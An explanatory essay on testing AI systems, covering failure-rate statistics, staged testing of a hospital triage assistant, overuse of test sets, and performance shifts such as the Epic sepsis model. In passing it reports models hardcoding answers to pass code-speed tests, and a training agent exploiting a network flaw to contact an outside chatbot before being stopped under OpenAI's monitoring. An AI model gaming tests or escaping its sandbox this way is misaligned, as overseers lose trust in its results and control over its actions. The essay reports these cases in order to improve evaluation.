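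Software agents are easier to test in one respect. Butler and Finelli made an exception for systems that receive few inputs and can be run much faster than real time. If a simulated refund conversation costs 10 cents, 3 million of them cost $300,000, which a large airline might be willing to pay. But in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) point out that when tests become cheap, the main doubts are about the test software and the grader. If the airline's grader misses half of the failures, 3 million clean results support only a bound of two failures per million. A grader that wrongly flags one good result in 10,000 would also produce 300 false alarms for people to check.

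The lowest failure rate that anyone can prove depends on the system, the evidence and the budget. Littlewood and Strigini reject the idea, which others have attributed to them, that this limit is fixed.

### Testing dangerous cases more often

Testers can reduce the number of cases by concentrating on those most likely to fail. In stratified sampling, for example, they oversample risky groups of tasks and reweight the results. Suppose the agent's payment tool rejects any bank account whose holder has a different name from the passenger. The agent can then pay the wrong person only when two customers share a name, which happens in 1% of requests. One wrong payment per million requests equals one per 10,000 shared-name requests, so the airline needs 30,000 shared-name cases without a wrong payment instead of 3 million ordinary ones.

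This saving depends on the other 99% of requests being safe. Proving that by testing would again take about 3 million cases, so the airline has to rely on the payment tool and verify separately that the tool works. The groups must also differ in their real failure rates. NIST found that question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for language models, so a tester's intuition about which cases are dangerous may be wrong.

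Importance sampling applies the same kind of reweighting to the conditions of each test. Testers make a dangerous combination of conditions more likely than it is in the field, then weight each failure by the combination's field probability divided by its test probability. Suppose that in one request out of 10,000, the database fails just as the customer sends the same request twice, and that the agent then pays twice in 1% of cases. That is one double payment per million requests. If the airline creates this coincidence in half of 20,000 simulated requests, it will see about 100 double payments. Each has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002, so the estimated rate is 100 × 0.0002/20,000, or one per million, with a margin of about 20%. Random sampling would need about 100 million requests to reach the same precision.

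The accuracy of the result depends on the assumed field probability. If the coincidence really happens once in 2,000 requests, there are five double payments per million, and the test results would not reveal the error. The simulator must also reproduce the failure correctly. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, note that such methods typically require validated models, detailed failure data or fully specified prior beliefs. Importance sampling can also miss faults that nobody suspected. The airline's test includes only 10,000 ordinary requests, so it would probably miss a fault that affects one ordinary request in 100,000, even though that fault would cause ten failures per million.

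### Giving credit for earlier evidence

Bayesian methods combine test results with a prior, which describes what assessors believed before the test and how strongly. They can base the prior on the system's design or the record of earlier versions. An ordinary Bayesian analysis needs a probability for every possible failure rate, which assessors can rarely justify. In conservative Bayesian inference, assessors state only the few beliefs they can defend, and the analysis uses the least favourable prior that fits those beliefs.

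Suppose the airline's assessors can defend 90% confidence that the agent fails at most once in 10 million tasks. In the least favourable case, the rate is exactly one in 10 million with a probability of 90%, and just above the target of one per million with a probability of 10%. After n clean cases, confidence that the agent meets the target is at least

0.9e^(−n/10,000,000) ÷ (0.9e^(−n/10,000,000) + 0.1e^(−n/1,000,000))

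This reaches 95% confidence after about 830,000 failure-free cases instead of 3 million. If the assessors start with only 50% confidence, they need about 3.3 million cases, so the prior doesn't reduce the amount of testing.

Strong priors are hard to justify. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has succeeded n times out of n, an observer who started with no knowledge of the method should give the next product a (n + 1)/(n + 2) probability of success. To reach 90%, the airline would need eight earlier agents that all met the standard, and the new agent would have to be similar to them. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) proposes the conservative method for self-driving cars but acknowledges that the method doesn't solve all the problems of extremely low failure rates.

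Basic versions of the method also assume that tests are independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) relaxes this assumption by using a separate failure probability for runs that follow a failure. Another weakness, examined by Salako and Muhammad, is that logs may record a failure without its type. In their example, a safety monitor makes four errors in 50,000 decisions: two needless interventions and two missed dangers. If the log shows only the total, assessors don't know how many of the errors were dangerous. Salako and Muhammad found that even cautious use of such data can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions.

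### Inferring rare failures from common ones

Testers can also count milder failures, which are more frequent, and use them to estimate the rate of serious ones. Suppose the refund agent selects the wrong customer 500 times per million requests but almost always corrects itself, and in past records one in 500 of these errors led to a wrong payment. The airline would estimate one wrong payment per million requests.

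The method assumes that this ratio stays the same. If an update removes half of the slips, but only ones that the agent would have corrected anyway, the forecast falls to one wrong payment per two million requests while the real rate doesn't change. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) discusses the same risk in using disengagement trends to support safety claims about self-driving cars. Littlewood and Strigini also note that software usually lacks an identifiable stress factor, such as a heavier load, from which testers could extrapolate.

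Pan and colleagues warn against multiplying the failure rates of separate safeguards without evidence that they fail independently, and cite evidence that agents built on the same model often fail together. Suppose an agent and an AI checker each miss one fraud in 1,000. If their errors are independent, both miss the same fraud only once in a million, and the airline could support its claim with a few thousand tests of each. But if all the errors fall on the hardest 5% of frauds, where each system independently misses one in 50, both miss the same fraud 20 times per million, even though each still misses only one in 1,000 overall. The airline should therefore test the agent and the checker together, on the same difficult frauds.

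## Testing from first prototype to release and after

Developers collect evidence in stages because some tests can't be run early. An airline, for example, can test its refund agent and its fraud checker together only once both exist. Other tests require a system that people can use or that runs on live data. Each stage ends at a gate, where the system must meet set thresholds before it moves on.

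Suppose a hospital wants an AI assistant for triage, the first assessment of patients who arrive at its emergency department. The assistant would read the nurse's notes, the vital signs and the patient's record, and suggest one of five levels of urgency. The nurse would decide. The department sees 60,000 patients a year, of whom 3,000 are critical, meaning they need treatment within minutes. Nurses currently underrate the urgency of 4% of critical patients, and the hospital wants to lower this to 1%. The table shows a possible testing plan, with invented thresholds.

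| Stage | Data and main metrics | Gate | Faults that often appear here first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Past visits; nurses' current error rate | Doctors, nurses and testers agree on what counts as a failure and how to measure it | Goals that nobody can test |
| Data | Past visits with outcomes; coverage of patient groups, label errors | The data resemble the hospital's patients, and a sealed test set is in safe hands | Missing groups, wrong labels |
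| Early model versions | Development set, then sealed set; recall, calibration, results by group | The model misses fewer than 5% of critical patients | Weak groups, reliance on irrelevant clues |
| Integrated system | Replayed visits in a copy of the record system; speed, consistency, behaviour when data are missing | 99.9% of answers arrive within five seconds, and the rest fail visibly | Wrong units, lost data, delays |
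| Trial with users | Simulated patients, real nurses; share of wrong suggestions that nurses correct | Nurses correct at least 80% of missed critical patients | Overreliance, confusing screens |
| Silent running | Live patients, hidden suggestions; misses compared with later outcomes | The model does about as well as on past visits | Information that arrives too late, a changed mix of patients |
| Limited release | Some shifts only; waiting times, harm, overrides | No more harm than on shifts without the assistant | Changed habits, longer queues |
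| Monitoring | All patients; weekly misses, missing inputs | Preset alarms lead to an investigation or a shutdown | Drift, side effects of updates |

The Department of Defense guidebook warns that if problems in the integrated system come from the model, developers may have to repeat some or all of the data preparation, training and testing.

The department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) divides testing into four areas that overlap in time: the model, systems integration, human-systems integration, and operational testing. The office counts any test under realistic mission conditions as operational, even during development, and wants testing in all four areas to continue after release. For the hospital, the overlap would mean showing nurses a mock-up of the screen while the developers are still choosing a model.

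### Why testers start before there is a model

Involving users early matters most for data. The guidebook recommends that users compare the data with their own working conditions at the start, because mismatches found during detailed design are expensive to fix. In a busy department, a nurse might mention that colleagues often enter the vital signs after deciding how urgent a case is. A model trained on completed records would then depend on information it won't have in use. If nobody asks the nurses, the developers probably won't discover this fault until silent running.

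Testers can get some evidence only if they ask for it early. If a supplier owns the training data, the hospital needs a contract that lets its testers inspect the data. The hospital also needs the assistant to log its inputs and how it reached each suggestion. The guidebook recommends this kind of logging because testers can generalise from a good result only if the system reached it for the right reasons.

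Early tests can also show whether developers are training for the wrong goal. The guidebook compares this to an office that rewards staff for the number of forms they process and gets sloppy work. If the hospital trained its assistant to agree with nurses' past decisions, the assistant would learn to underrate the same patients the nurses did. Improving a model's typical behaviour can also make its worst behaviour worse, and average results may hide this. The guidebook therefore recommends extra early tests with unusual inputs.

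The case for starting early is strongest for things that are hard to add later, such as data rights and logs. The usual economic argument is that faults cost more to fix the later they are found. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, repeat it as a reason to assess systems at several points. Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2017), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, looked for this effect in 171 software projects and did not find that later fixes consistently took more effort. Those were ordinary software projects, though, and collecting new patient data and retraining a model may well cost more than changing a few lines of code.

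### How repeated use wears out a test set

The hospital's developers will probably compare many versions of the model. Suppose they score 50 versions on the same 1,000 past patients, and every version would give the right urgency level for 85% of new patients. Each score has a standard error of 1.1 percentage points. If the versions' errors were independent, the best of the 50 would score about 87.5% on average, by luck.

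The problem gets worse when developers use each score to decide what to try next, as Blum and Hardt (2015) show in *The Ladder*. Suppose half of 1,000 test patients are urgent, and a developer without a model submits 100 lists of random yes-or-no answers. Each list scores close to 50%. The developer keeps the lists that score above 50%, reverses the answers in those that score below, and then takes the majority answer for each patient across all the lists. These majority answers score about 60% because the earlier scores revealed information about the test set, but the same method would do no better than a coin toss on new patients.

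Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder method, reports a new score only if it beats the best previous one by a set margin. If the best score is 85% and the margin is one point, the method reports 85% for a version that scores 85.6% and also for one that scores 70%. The random lists then reveal almost nothing. The drawback is that developers can't see small improvements, even real ones.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) propose another method in *The Reusable Holdout*. Software keeps the test set hidden and compares each result on it with the result on the training data. If the two differ by less than a threshold, with some random noise added, the developer sees only the training result, which contains no new information about the hidden set. If they differ by more, the developer sees the hidden result with noise added. Only these hidden results count toward a fixed limit, so developers can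 check a very large number of results before replacing the set. In an experiment on data with no real pattern, ordinary reuse of a test set gave an apparent accuracy above 60%, while the new method gave roughly the true figure of 50%.

Overfitting to test sets has often been milder than these examples suggest. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for two image benchmarks that researchers had used for years. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on one and 11 to 14 on the other. But the models ranked in nearly the same order, and gains in accuracy from one model to another were larger on the new sets than on the old ones. This suggests that accuracy fell because the new images were slightly harder, not because the models had been tuned to the old test sets. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019) compared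 the public and final rankings of more than 100 Kaggle competitions, where contestants can check their scores repeatedly, and found little substantial overfitting.

Language models give more cause for concern. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, wrote new questions to match a popular benchmark. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new questions, though the leading models showed little difference. The drop may be due more to leaked questions than to repeated scoring. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that Meta privately tested 27 variants on a public ranking of chatbots before it released Llama 4, which gave it a clear opportunity to select the variant that scored best.

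The reassuring studies are also about people who were mostly trying to build good models. An AI agent that tries thousands of changes to raise a score may behave more like the developer with the random lists. *LLM4LLM* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) notes that language models asked to speed up code sometimes write programs that contain the answers to the fixed tests instead of computing them.

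The hospital can protect its sealed test set by giving it to someone outside the development team, who replies only "pass" or "fail". Suppose the set contains 1,000 critical patients, and a model passes if it misses at most 36. A model with a true miss rate of 5% would then pass by luck about 2% of the time. If the team may try five times, the chance that an inadequate model eventually passes can reach about 11%. Lowering the limit to 32 misses would keep that chance below 2.5%. The calculation stays valid even if the team changes the model after each attempt, because every reply before the first pass is "fail", which doesn't reveal which patients the model missed. After the fifth attempt, the hospital needs new patients for its sealed set.

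### From a component to the whole system

A model that passes on sealed data may still fail when it runs as part of a larger software system. Zeng and colleagues describe a simple case in which an AI agent rewrote the code for one layer of an image-recognition model, with speed as the only goal. When tested on its own, the new code was much faster than the old, but the full model became slower when the researchers added the new code to it.

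The cause was the cache, a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. In the separate test, the layer received fresh random inputs, which the computer had to fetch from slower memory, and the new code handled this well. In the full model, the previous layer had just produced the inputs, so they were still in the cache. The old code was already fast with cached inputs, so the new code lost its advantage.

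Separate tests can also miss outright errors. A program may read past the end of its own data without crashing if the neighbouring memory is accessible, as it often is in a small test. In the full model, the same mistake can crash the program. An improvement may also help only part of the job. For example, code that speeds up reading a prompt may not speed up writing the answer.

Zeng and colleagues therefore check new code in four steps: by itself, with real inputs and stricter safety checks, inside the target model, and in the complete workload. They accept a change only if it makes the whole model faster. All ten language models they tested became faster, by an average factor of 3.9 on one type of processor and 7.0 on another, compared with standard unoptimised code. They didn't run the same search without the third step, so the study doesn't measure how much it contributed, but testing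 the code only by itself would have let the harmful change through.

The guidebook recommends integrating a model in stages for similar reasons. It suggests starting in a purely digital simulation, then adding some real hardware, then moving to a prototype and finally to a nearly finished system. The hospital could first connect the assistant to a copy of its record system, then to the devices that measure vital signs, and repeat the same tests each time. If the assistant starts rating every patient with a fever as normal after the second step, the testers know to check the devices, one of which may be sending temperatures in different units.

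### From users to live patients

A trial with users tests the nurse and the assistant together. The guidebook advises against relying on engineers or hand-picked experts ("golden" crews), and recommends testing whether people understand the information during realistic surges of work. Suppose 20 nurses each assess a series of simulated critical patients at the pace of a busy Saturday night, and the assistant underrates the urgency of ten patients in each series. If the nurses correct 160 of these 200 errors, their correction rate is 80%. The hospital should also count how often nurses reject correct suggestions, because a nurse who ignores the assistant will still correct many of its errors.

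NIST's Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme, launched in 2024, tests the same application at three levels. Model testing checks whether the application can do what its developer claims. In red teaming, people deliberately try to make it fail. In field testing, people use it as they normally would. Testing at only one level could miss differences in how the application behaves. For example, one task in the pilot required an application to discuss television series without giving away the plot. An application might refuse to answer a direct question about the ending, but reveal it to an attacker who asks for a summary of the final scene, or to an ordinary viewer who asks whether a favourite character returns next season.

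Silent running comes closer to real use without exposing patients to the assistant's mistakes. The assistant receives live data and makes suggestions, but nobody in the department sees them. Testers later compare its suggestions with the nurses' decisions and the patients' outcomes.

*The Silent Trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes tests of a model that predicts blocked kidneys in infants. On past patients, the model had a discrimination of 0.90. In the first silent trial, where its predictions did not affect treatment, this fell to 0.50, no better than chance. The team found that the infants' ages, the side of the affected kidney and the format of the images had all changed. After corrections, discrimination rose to between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further silent trials.

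The triage assistant would need four months of silent running to assess 1,000 critical patients, but silent running would expose a serious fault much sooner. In one month, with 250 critical patients, an assistant that misses 3.5% of them would miss about nine. If late vital signs raised the rate to 20%, it would miss about 50. Silent running can't show how nurses respond to the suggestions, though, because they never see them.

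In a limited release, nurses use the assistant in their actual work, but only on some shifts. The guidebook recommends introducing a system in phases, with fewer functions or selected users, to reduce risk. The hospital should choose the shifts at random. If it used the assistant only on quiet weekday mornings, it couldn't tell whether shorter waits came from the assistant or from the time of day. Random shifts might also reveal effects that earlier stages couldn't, such as longer waits for critical patients because the assistant marks too many others as urgent.

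### Monitoring after release

Performance may drift after release as patients, equipment or software change. The guidebook recommends setting thresholds that trigger an intervention. A lower threshold detects problems sooner but causes more false alarms. The hospital sees about 58 critical patients a week, so an assistant with a miss rate of 3.5% misses about two of them. If six or more misses in a week trigger an alarm, chance alone will set it off about once a year. If the miss rate doubles, the alarm will take almost five weeks on average to go off. By then, the assistant will have missed about nine more critical patients than usual.

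A lower alarm threshold would catch the change sooner, but staff might stop taking the alarms seriously. A better solution is to monitor inputs as well. If the share of patients without a recorded blood pressure jumps from 2% to 30% after a software update, the hospital can see this within hours, long before it knows which patients the assistant misjudged.

The hospital also has to keep its test team and equipment after release. The guidebook points out that a department might give these up for an ordinary system, but a learned model needs them each time it is retrained. A project budget can easily leave out this continuing cost.

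### Thresholds that depend on autonomy

The hospital's limit for the model follows from the role it gives the nurse:

critical patients whom both miss = model's miss rate × (1 − nurses' correction rate)

If the model misses 5% of cases and nurses correct 80% of these errors, 1% of cases are missed by both, which meets the hospital's target. If nurses come to trust the assistant and correct only half of its errors, this rises to 2.5%, even though the model hasn't changed. The hospital should therefore measure the correction rate again after release.

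If the hospital later wants the assistant to send patients to the waiting room by itself, the model's own miss rate must stay below 1%. To keep the chance of passing by luck as small as before, the model could miss at most three of the 1,000 critical patients in a sealed test set, instead of 36. The hospital would also need a way to stop the assistant, since no nurse would approve each decision. US defence policy takes a similar approach to autonomous weapons, which need extra reviews before development and before use. Testers must show that a person or an automatic monitor can stop the system if it behaves unexpectedly.

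### OpenAI's three stages

OpenAI bases its requirements on capability as well as autonomy. Its *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before deployment for a model that reaches a "High" level of dangerous capability, and during development as well for one that reaches the "Critical" level. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first model to reach the Critical level, in cybersecurity.

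OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the company's three-stage approach: research, use by employees, and release to the public. A safety review of the model and its safeguards comes before each move to the next stage. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a detailed account in Japanese, explains how the tests change.

During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it can't yet count on the model's training to prevent harm. Before employees try the model in their daily work, OpenAI tests whether it attempts to get around security restrictions and replays records of earlier coding work. During this internal use, the model can reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. Before public release, OpenAI adds tests, including automated attacks and, for its most capable models, tests by outsiders.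 It also reviews the alarms the model set off while employees were using it. After release, investigators look for misuse across many accounts, which a check of single conversations could miss.

An incident on 20 September 2026 shows why a single barrier isn't enough. An agent in training used a flaw in the network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but stopping the job took two and a half hours. OpenAI has since built a central control that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

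OpenAI runs these reviews and also benefits from a release. Its board's safety committee oversees the process, and in November the company gave four outside organisations access to some internal records and models. One of them, Apollo Research, will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they have less than the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not just because a finding is unfavourable.

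### What European law requires

In the European Union, the hospital would have less freedom to choose its own plan, because the AI Act lists emergency patient triage as a high-risk use. Developers of high-risk systems must test them before release against metrics and thresholds they have set in advance. Their training, validation and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data must also reflect the place and setting of use, so a model built on records from rural clinics may need more data before a city hospital can use it. The system must be appropriately accurate and robust throughout its life, though the Act gives no figure for what is appropriate. Developers must state the system's accuracy in its instructions.

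The Act also allows tests under real-world conditions before release. These can normally last up to six months, and they can be extended once by the same length of time. The developer needs approval for its test plan and informed consent from the people involved, and must be able to reverse or disregard the system's output. Silent running could easily meet the condition about output. Consent is harder to get, since some critical patients are unconscious. After release, developers must monitor their systems.

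These requirements don't apply yet. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that a new regulation postponed them by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for stand-alone high-risk systems such as those used in triage. The deadline is August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, and this later date may apply to triage software that counts as a medical device. The rules on risk management and data stay the same. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes are mostly cosmetic and that the Act still demands too much of high-risk systems. The European Commission estimates that compliance adds €23,850 to €40,400 to the cost of each system for certain high-risk systems (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*). A hospital could probably afford that for one triage assistant, but a small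 company with ten products might struggle.

### Costs, delays and evidence of benefit

Staged testing also takes time, and developers under competitive pressure may cut it short. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentions reports that OpenAI greatly shortened its safety reviews after GPT-4. Johannes Heidecke, the company's head of preparedness, said that automation had helped it strike "a good balance". Automation can speed up the grading of past cases, but a test that needs 1,000 new critical patients still has to wait for them to arrive.

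Delay can also harm patients. If the triage assistant works as planned, it lowers the share of critical patients who are underrated from 4% to 1%, so each month of silent running means seven or eight avoidable errors among 250 patients. If the assistant has a serious fault that raises the share to 10%, releasing it and noticing the fault after a month would cause 15 extra errors. On these figures, a month of silent running is worthwhile if the chance of such a fault is above one in three. A four-month silent run would mean about 30 avoidable errors and mostly add information about smaller faults. The hospital would do better to run the assistant silently for a month and then begin a limited release, which also exposes fewer patients to any remaining fault.

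Most of the evidence that staged testing improves outcomes comes from single cases. The silent trial of the kidney model revealed a severe failure that tests on past patients had missed, and the in-model check caught code that would have slowed a system down. But OpenAI's sycophantic update in April 2025 got through a limited release because the company measured the wrong thing. An extra stage helps only if it can reveal faults that the other stages can't.

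Kim and colleagues tested their method for assessing the whole life cycle on two real systems, one that labels business documents and one that helps a public agency allocate housing. The method identified specific problems in both, and six interviews with experts also supported it. But the researchers don't claim that a better process causes better results. They say that showing this would take long-term studies across many fields. No such study seems to exist for the full sequence of stages, so a hospital has to justify each stage by the faults that stage is likely to reveal.

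## How performance changes with new data, places and times

A model can lose accuracy on new data even when the task, the scoring rule and the source of the data stay the same, as Recht and colleagues found when they rebuilt the test sets of two image benchmarks. One was ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For its new test set, they took photographs from the same website and a similar period, gave paid workers the original labelling instructions, and assembled 10,000 images. The best model's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. Across all the models, the scores roughly followed a straight line:

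new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2 percentage points

A model that scored 80% on the original images would therefore score about 69% on the new ones.

Chance can't explain the drop, because with 10,000 images it changes a score by only about one point. The researchers attributed the drop to the new photographs being slightly harder, and a further test supported this. When they kept only the easiest images in their pool, the models recovered their original accuracy almost exactly. Small differences in how people chose the photographs had apparently reduced the models' accuracy by as much as the field had improved it in about five years.

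### Hospitals, cameras and satellites

Changes in real use are usually larger. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collects ten datasets in which the test data come from new places, times or groups of people. Corso and colleagues later took their wildlife, satellite and cancer tasks from it. The table shows results for models with standard training.

| Task and measure | What changes | Score without the change | Score with the change |
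|---|---|---|---|
| Finding tumours in tissue images, accuracy | Hospital | 93.2% | 70.3% |
| Identifying animals, F1 averaged over species | Cameras | 47.0% | 31.0% |
| Classifying land use from satellites, accuracy in the worst region | Years | 48.6% | 32.3% |
| Detecting heads of wheat, accuracy | Fields | 63.3% | 49.6% |
| Completing code, accuracy on names of methods and classes | Software projects | 75.4% | 67.9% |

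The size of a performance gap depends on what testers compare. Wheat heads are harder to tell apart where wheat grows densely, so even a model trained on local images may do worse there. For the wheat and satellite tasks, the researchers tested two models on the same new images, after training one of them on some data from the new setting. Since the images are equally hard for both models, the gap between them comes from the other model's unfamiliarity with the setting.

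Training a model specifically on the groups or locations where performance is poor can help explain the problem. In data on pedestrians stopped by the New York police, models that predicted who had a weapon did much worse for some racial groups and locations. Training on those groups or locations didn't help, so the researchers attributed the difference to noisier records, which may have resulted from biased policing.

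Koh and colleagues chose datasets with large drops in performance, so their collection doesn't show how common such drops are. They left out a driving dataset in which object recognition was not appreciably worse in new locations, and several changes of product category, reviewer or year in online reviews that lowered performance only modestly.

Pre-training has since closed much of the gap for hospitals but not for wildlife cameras. *Towards Precision Photometric Type Ia Supernova Cosmology with Machine Learning* (2024), which also covers these two tasks, reports that pre-training raised accuracy at the unseen hospital from 65.2% to 91.4%, but raised the F1 score on unseen cameras only from 30.4% to 31.2%.

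The best recent tumour models transfer between hospitals almost perfectly. Koyun (2026), in *PRISM*, tested eight pre-trained models on tissue images from five hospitals, training a simple classifier for each model on one hospital's images and testing it at each of the others, for 20 training-test pairs. Average discrimination (the chance of ranking a tumour image above a normal one) ranged from 0.885 for CLIP, a general-purpose model, to 0.996 for VIRCHOW2, which specialises in tissue images.

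Models without such pre-training can still perform much worse at new hospitals. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) reports a model with 96.6% accuracy at its training hospitals but 78.7% and 67.3% at two others. Accuracy and discrimination aren't directly comparable, but the contrast is probably too large for the choice of metric to explain.

### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, a maker of hospital record software, released a model in 2018 that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Epic reported a discrimination of 0.76 to 0.83. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found a discrimination of 0.63. At the alert threshold examined, the model flagged a third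 of the patients with sepsis, and only 12% of its alerts were correct.

Epic's evaluation of its sepsis model and the one at the new hospital differed in how they defined sepsis as well as in their patients. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considers imprecise. Results from a single network of nine hospitals are better evidence of how performance varies by place. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model's discrimination in that network ranged from 0.54 to 0.72.

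Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a clinical definition of sepsis and a different type of model, and each hospital can train it further on data from its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it over 227,091 patient visits in four health systems, all of which had done this local training.

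| Health system | Visits with sepsis | Discrimination | Score threshold that catches 60% | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

This time the developer's tests predicted performance in the field well. Epic had reported scores of 0.83 to 0.86, and only Michigan's was slightly below that range. The old version scored between 0.65 and 0.84 on the same visits. Epic had changed the definition, the model and the training data at the same time, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the local training. In August 2025, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the old version.

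Even when a model discriminates well, one hospital may not be able to copy another's settings. If Michigan used Emory's threshold of 37 instead of 14, the model would catch fewer than 60% of Michigan's septic patients.

The study also left out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour before a blood count was available, because the model's scores aren't dependable at that point. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases, so a threshold that catches 60% of the remaining cases catches only about 42% of all cases.

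### Other hospital models, good and bad

Epic's first sepsis model performed unusually poorly, but other Epic models also fell short. Patel and colleagues combined 22 outside studies of Epic's models, covering over 2.3 million patients.

| What the model predicts | Discrimination reported by Epic | Discrimination in outside studies |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden deterioration | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Death in intensive care | 0.90 | 0.89 (one study) |
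| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Death, for end-of-life planning | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Sepsis, first version | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 |

On average, the deterioration model did about as well as Epic reported, but results for individual groups of patients ranged from 0.63 to 0.85. Even within one network, results at seven hospitals differed by up to 0.13, so the average can overstate how well the model works at a particular hospital.

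The end-of-life model's score dropped partly because of whom the researchers tested. The model scored 0.71 and 0.73 in the two studies that included only cancer patients, and 0.82 in the third, which covered people aged 65 and over in general. Ranking a healthy retired person below a dying one is easier than ranking people who are all seriously ill. A developer's figure for a mixed population can therefore be correct but of little use to a cancer clinic.

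### Why the results change

Equipment and patients often change together. Hospitals stain tissue differently and use different scanners. According to *An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI* (2025), two large collections of chest X-rays differ markedly in image contrast, the position from which technicians took the images, and how common each disease is. If a model does worse on the second collection, the score alone isn't enough to tell which difference is responsible.

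Patients can also have a form of the same disease that is harder to detect. Wong and colleagues suggest that the sepsis model is better at detecting infections that patients had before they arrived than those they caught in hospital. At Emory, 72% of sepsis cases began in the emergency department, compared with 39% at Michigan, where the model did worst. Michigan's hospital also treats more complex patients, so the study can't separate these two explanations.

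Models may also learn shortcuts, which are clues that work only in the data they trained on. Suppose a company trains a filter to detect malicious instructions to a chatbot. If most of its malicious examples come from one collection with unusual punctuation, the filter may learn to detect the punctuation. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested such filters on collections that the developers had left out of training. One filter did 8.4 percentage points worse on these collections than on familiar ones. The best of seven standard remedies recovered only 0.7 points. Clues to the source overlapped with clues to malice, so removing the source clues also removed useful information.

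The share of flags that are correct also depends on how often cases occur, as with the airline's fraud filter. In Oregon, at the threshold in the table, the sepsis model catches 60% of septic patients and wrongly flags 12% of the others. Sepsis occurs in 6.4% of visits there, so about a quarter of the model's flags are correct. If sepsis were as rare as at MetroHealth and the error rates stayed the same, about 8% of the flags would be correct.

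Finally, the model may change what doctors do. The clinical definition of sepsis in the study of Epic's second version counts only patients who receive antibiotics and a test for infection. If an alert prompts a doctor to order both, a borderline patient may count as a sepsis case and the alert will look correct. Wong and colleagues found no change in the rate of sepsis after the four health systems introduced the new version, which suggests that this effect was small. But all four had already received alerts from the old version, so their doctors' habits may have changed earlier.

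### Changes over time

The satellite task in WILDS resembles releasing a model and never updating it. Its training images date from 2002 to 2013 and its test images from 2016 to 2018. On the later images, a standard model classified about 55% correctly in the Americas and 33% in Africa. Koh and colleagues found that the gap between regions appeared only on the later images, so a developer who tested every region in 2013 would not have seen it.

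A sudden change can reduce performance as much as years of gradual drift. Koh and colleagues cite a study in which performance dropped after a switch between electronic record systems. The Covid-19 epidemic also changed the mix of chest X-rays that hospitals took. Faults can vary even without such an event. ChatGPT's faults varied from week to week while the same model was in service.

Models don't always get worse with age. In the studies that Patel and colleagues reviewed, Epic's first sepsis model scored 0.63 at the University of Michigan in a 2021 paper and 0.62 in a 2024 paper. The deterioration model scored 0.80 there in 2021, among patients without Covid-19, and 0.83 in 2023. The papers cover different patients, so small differences mean little, but neither model shows a marked decline. The sepsis model was already poor in the 2021 paper, so monitoring only for a decline would not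 have detected the problem.

### When the original score predicts the new one

Even when scores fall on new data, the model that did best on the original test often still does best. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) compared scores on original and shifted data for more than 3,000 models, from simple statistical methods to large neural networks. After stretching the scale near 0% and 100%, where scores have little room to move, they found that accuracy on the original data explained 99.6% of the variation in accuracy on the rebuilt ImageNet and 98.4% on later satellite images.

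Training a model for longer, or on more data of the same kind, improved its accuracy on both old and new data, but its accuracy on new data was no higher than its accuracy on old data would predict. Similarly, *CNS-Bench* (2025) found that larger models did better on newly altered images, but their higher accuracy on the original images explained the advantage.

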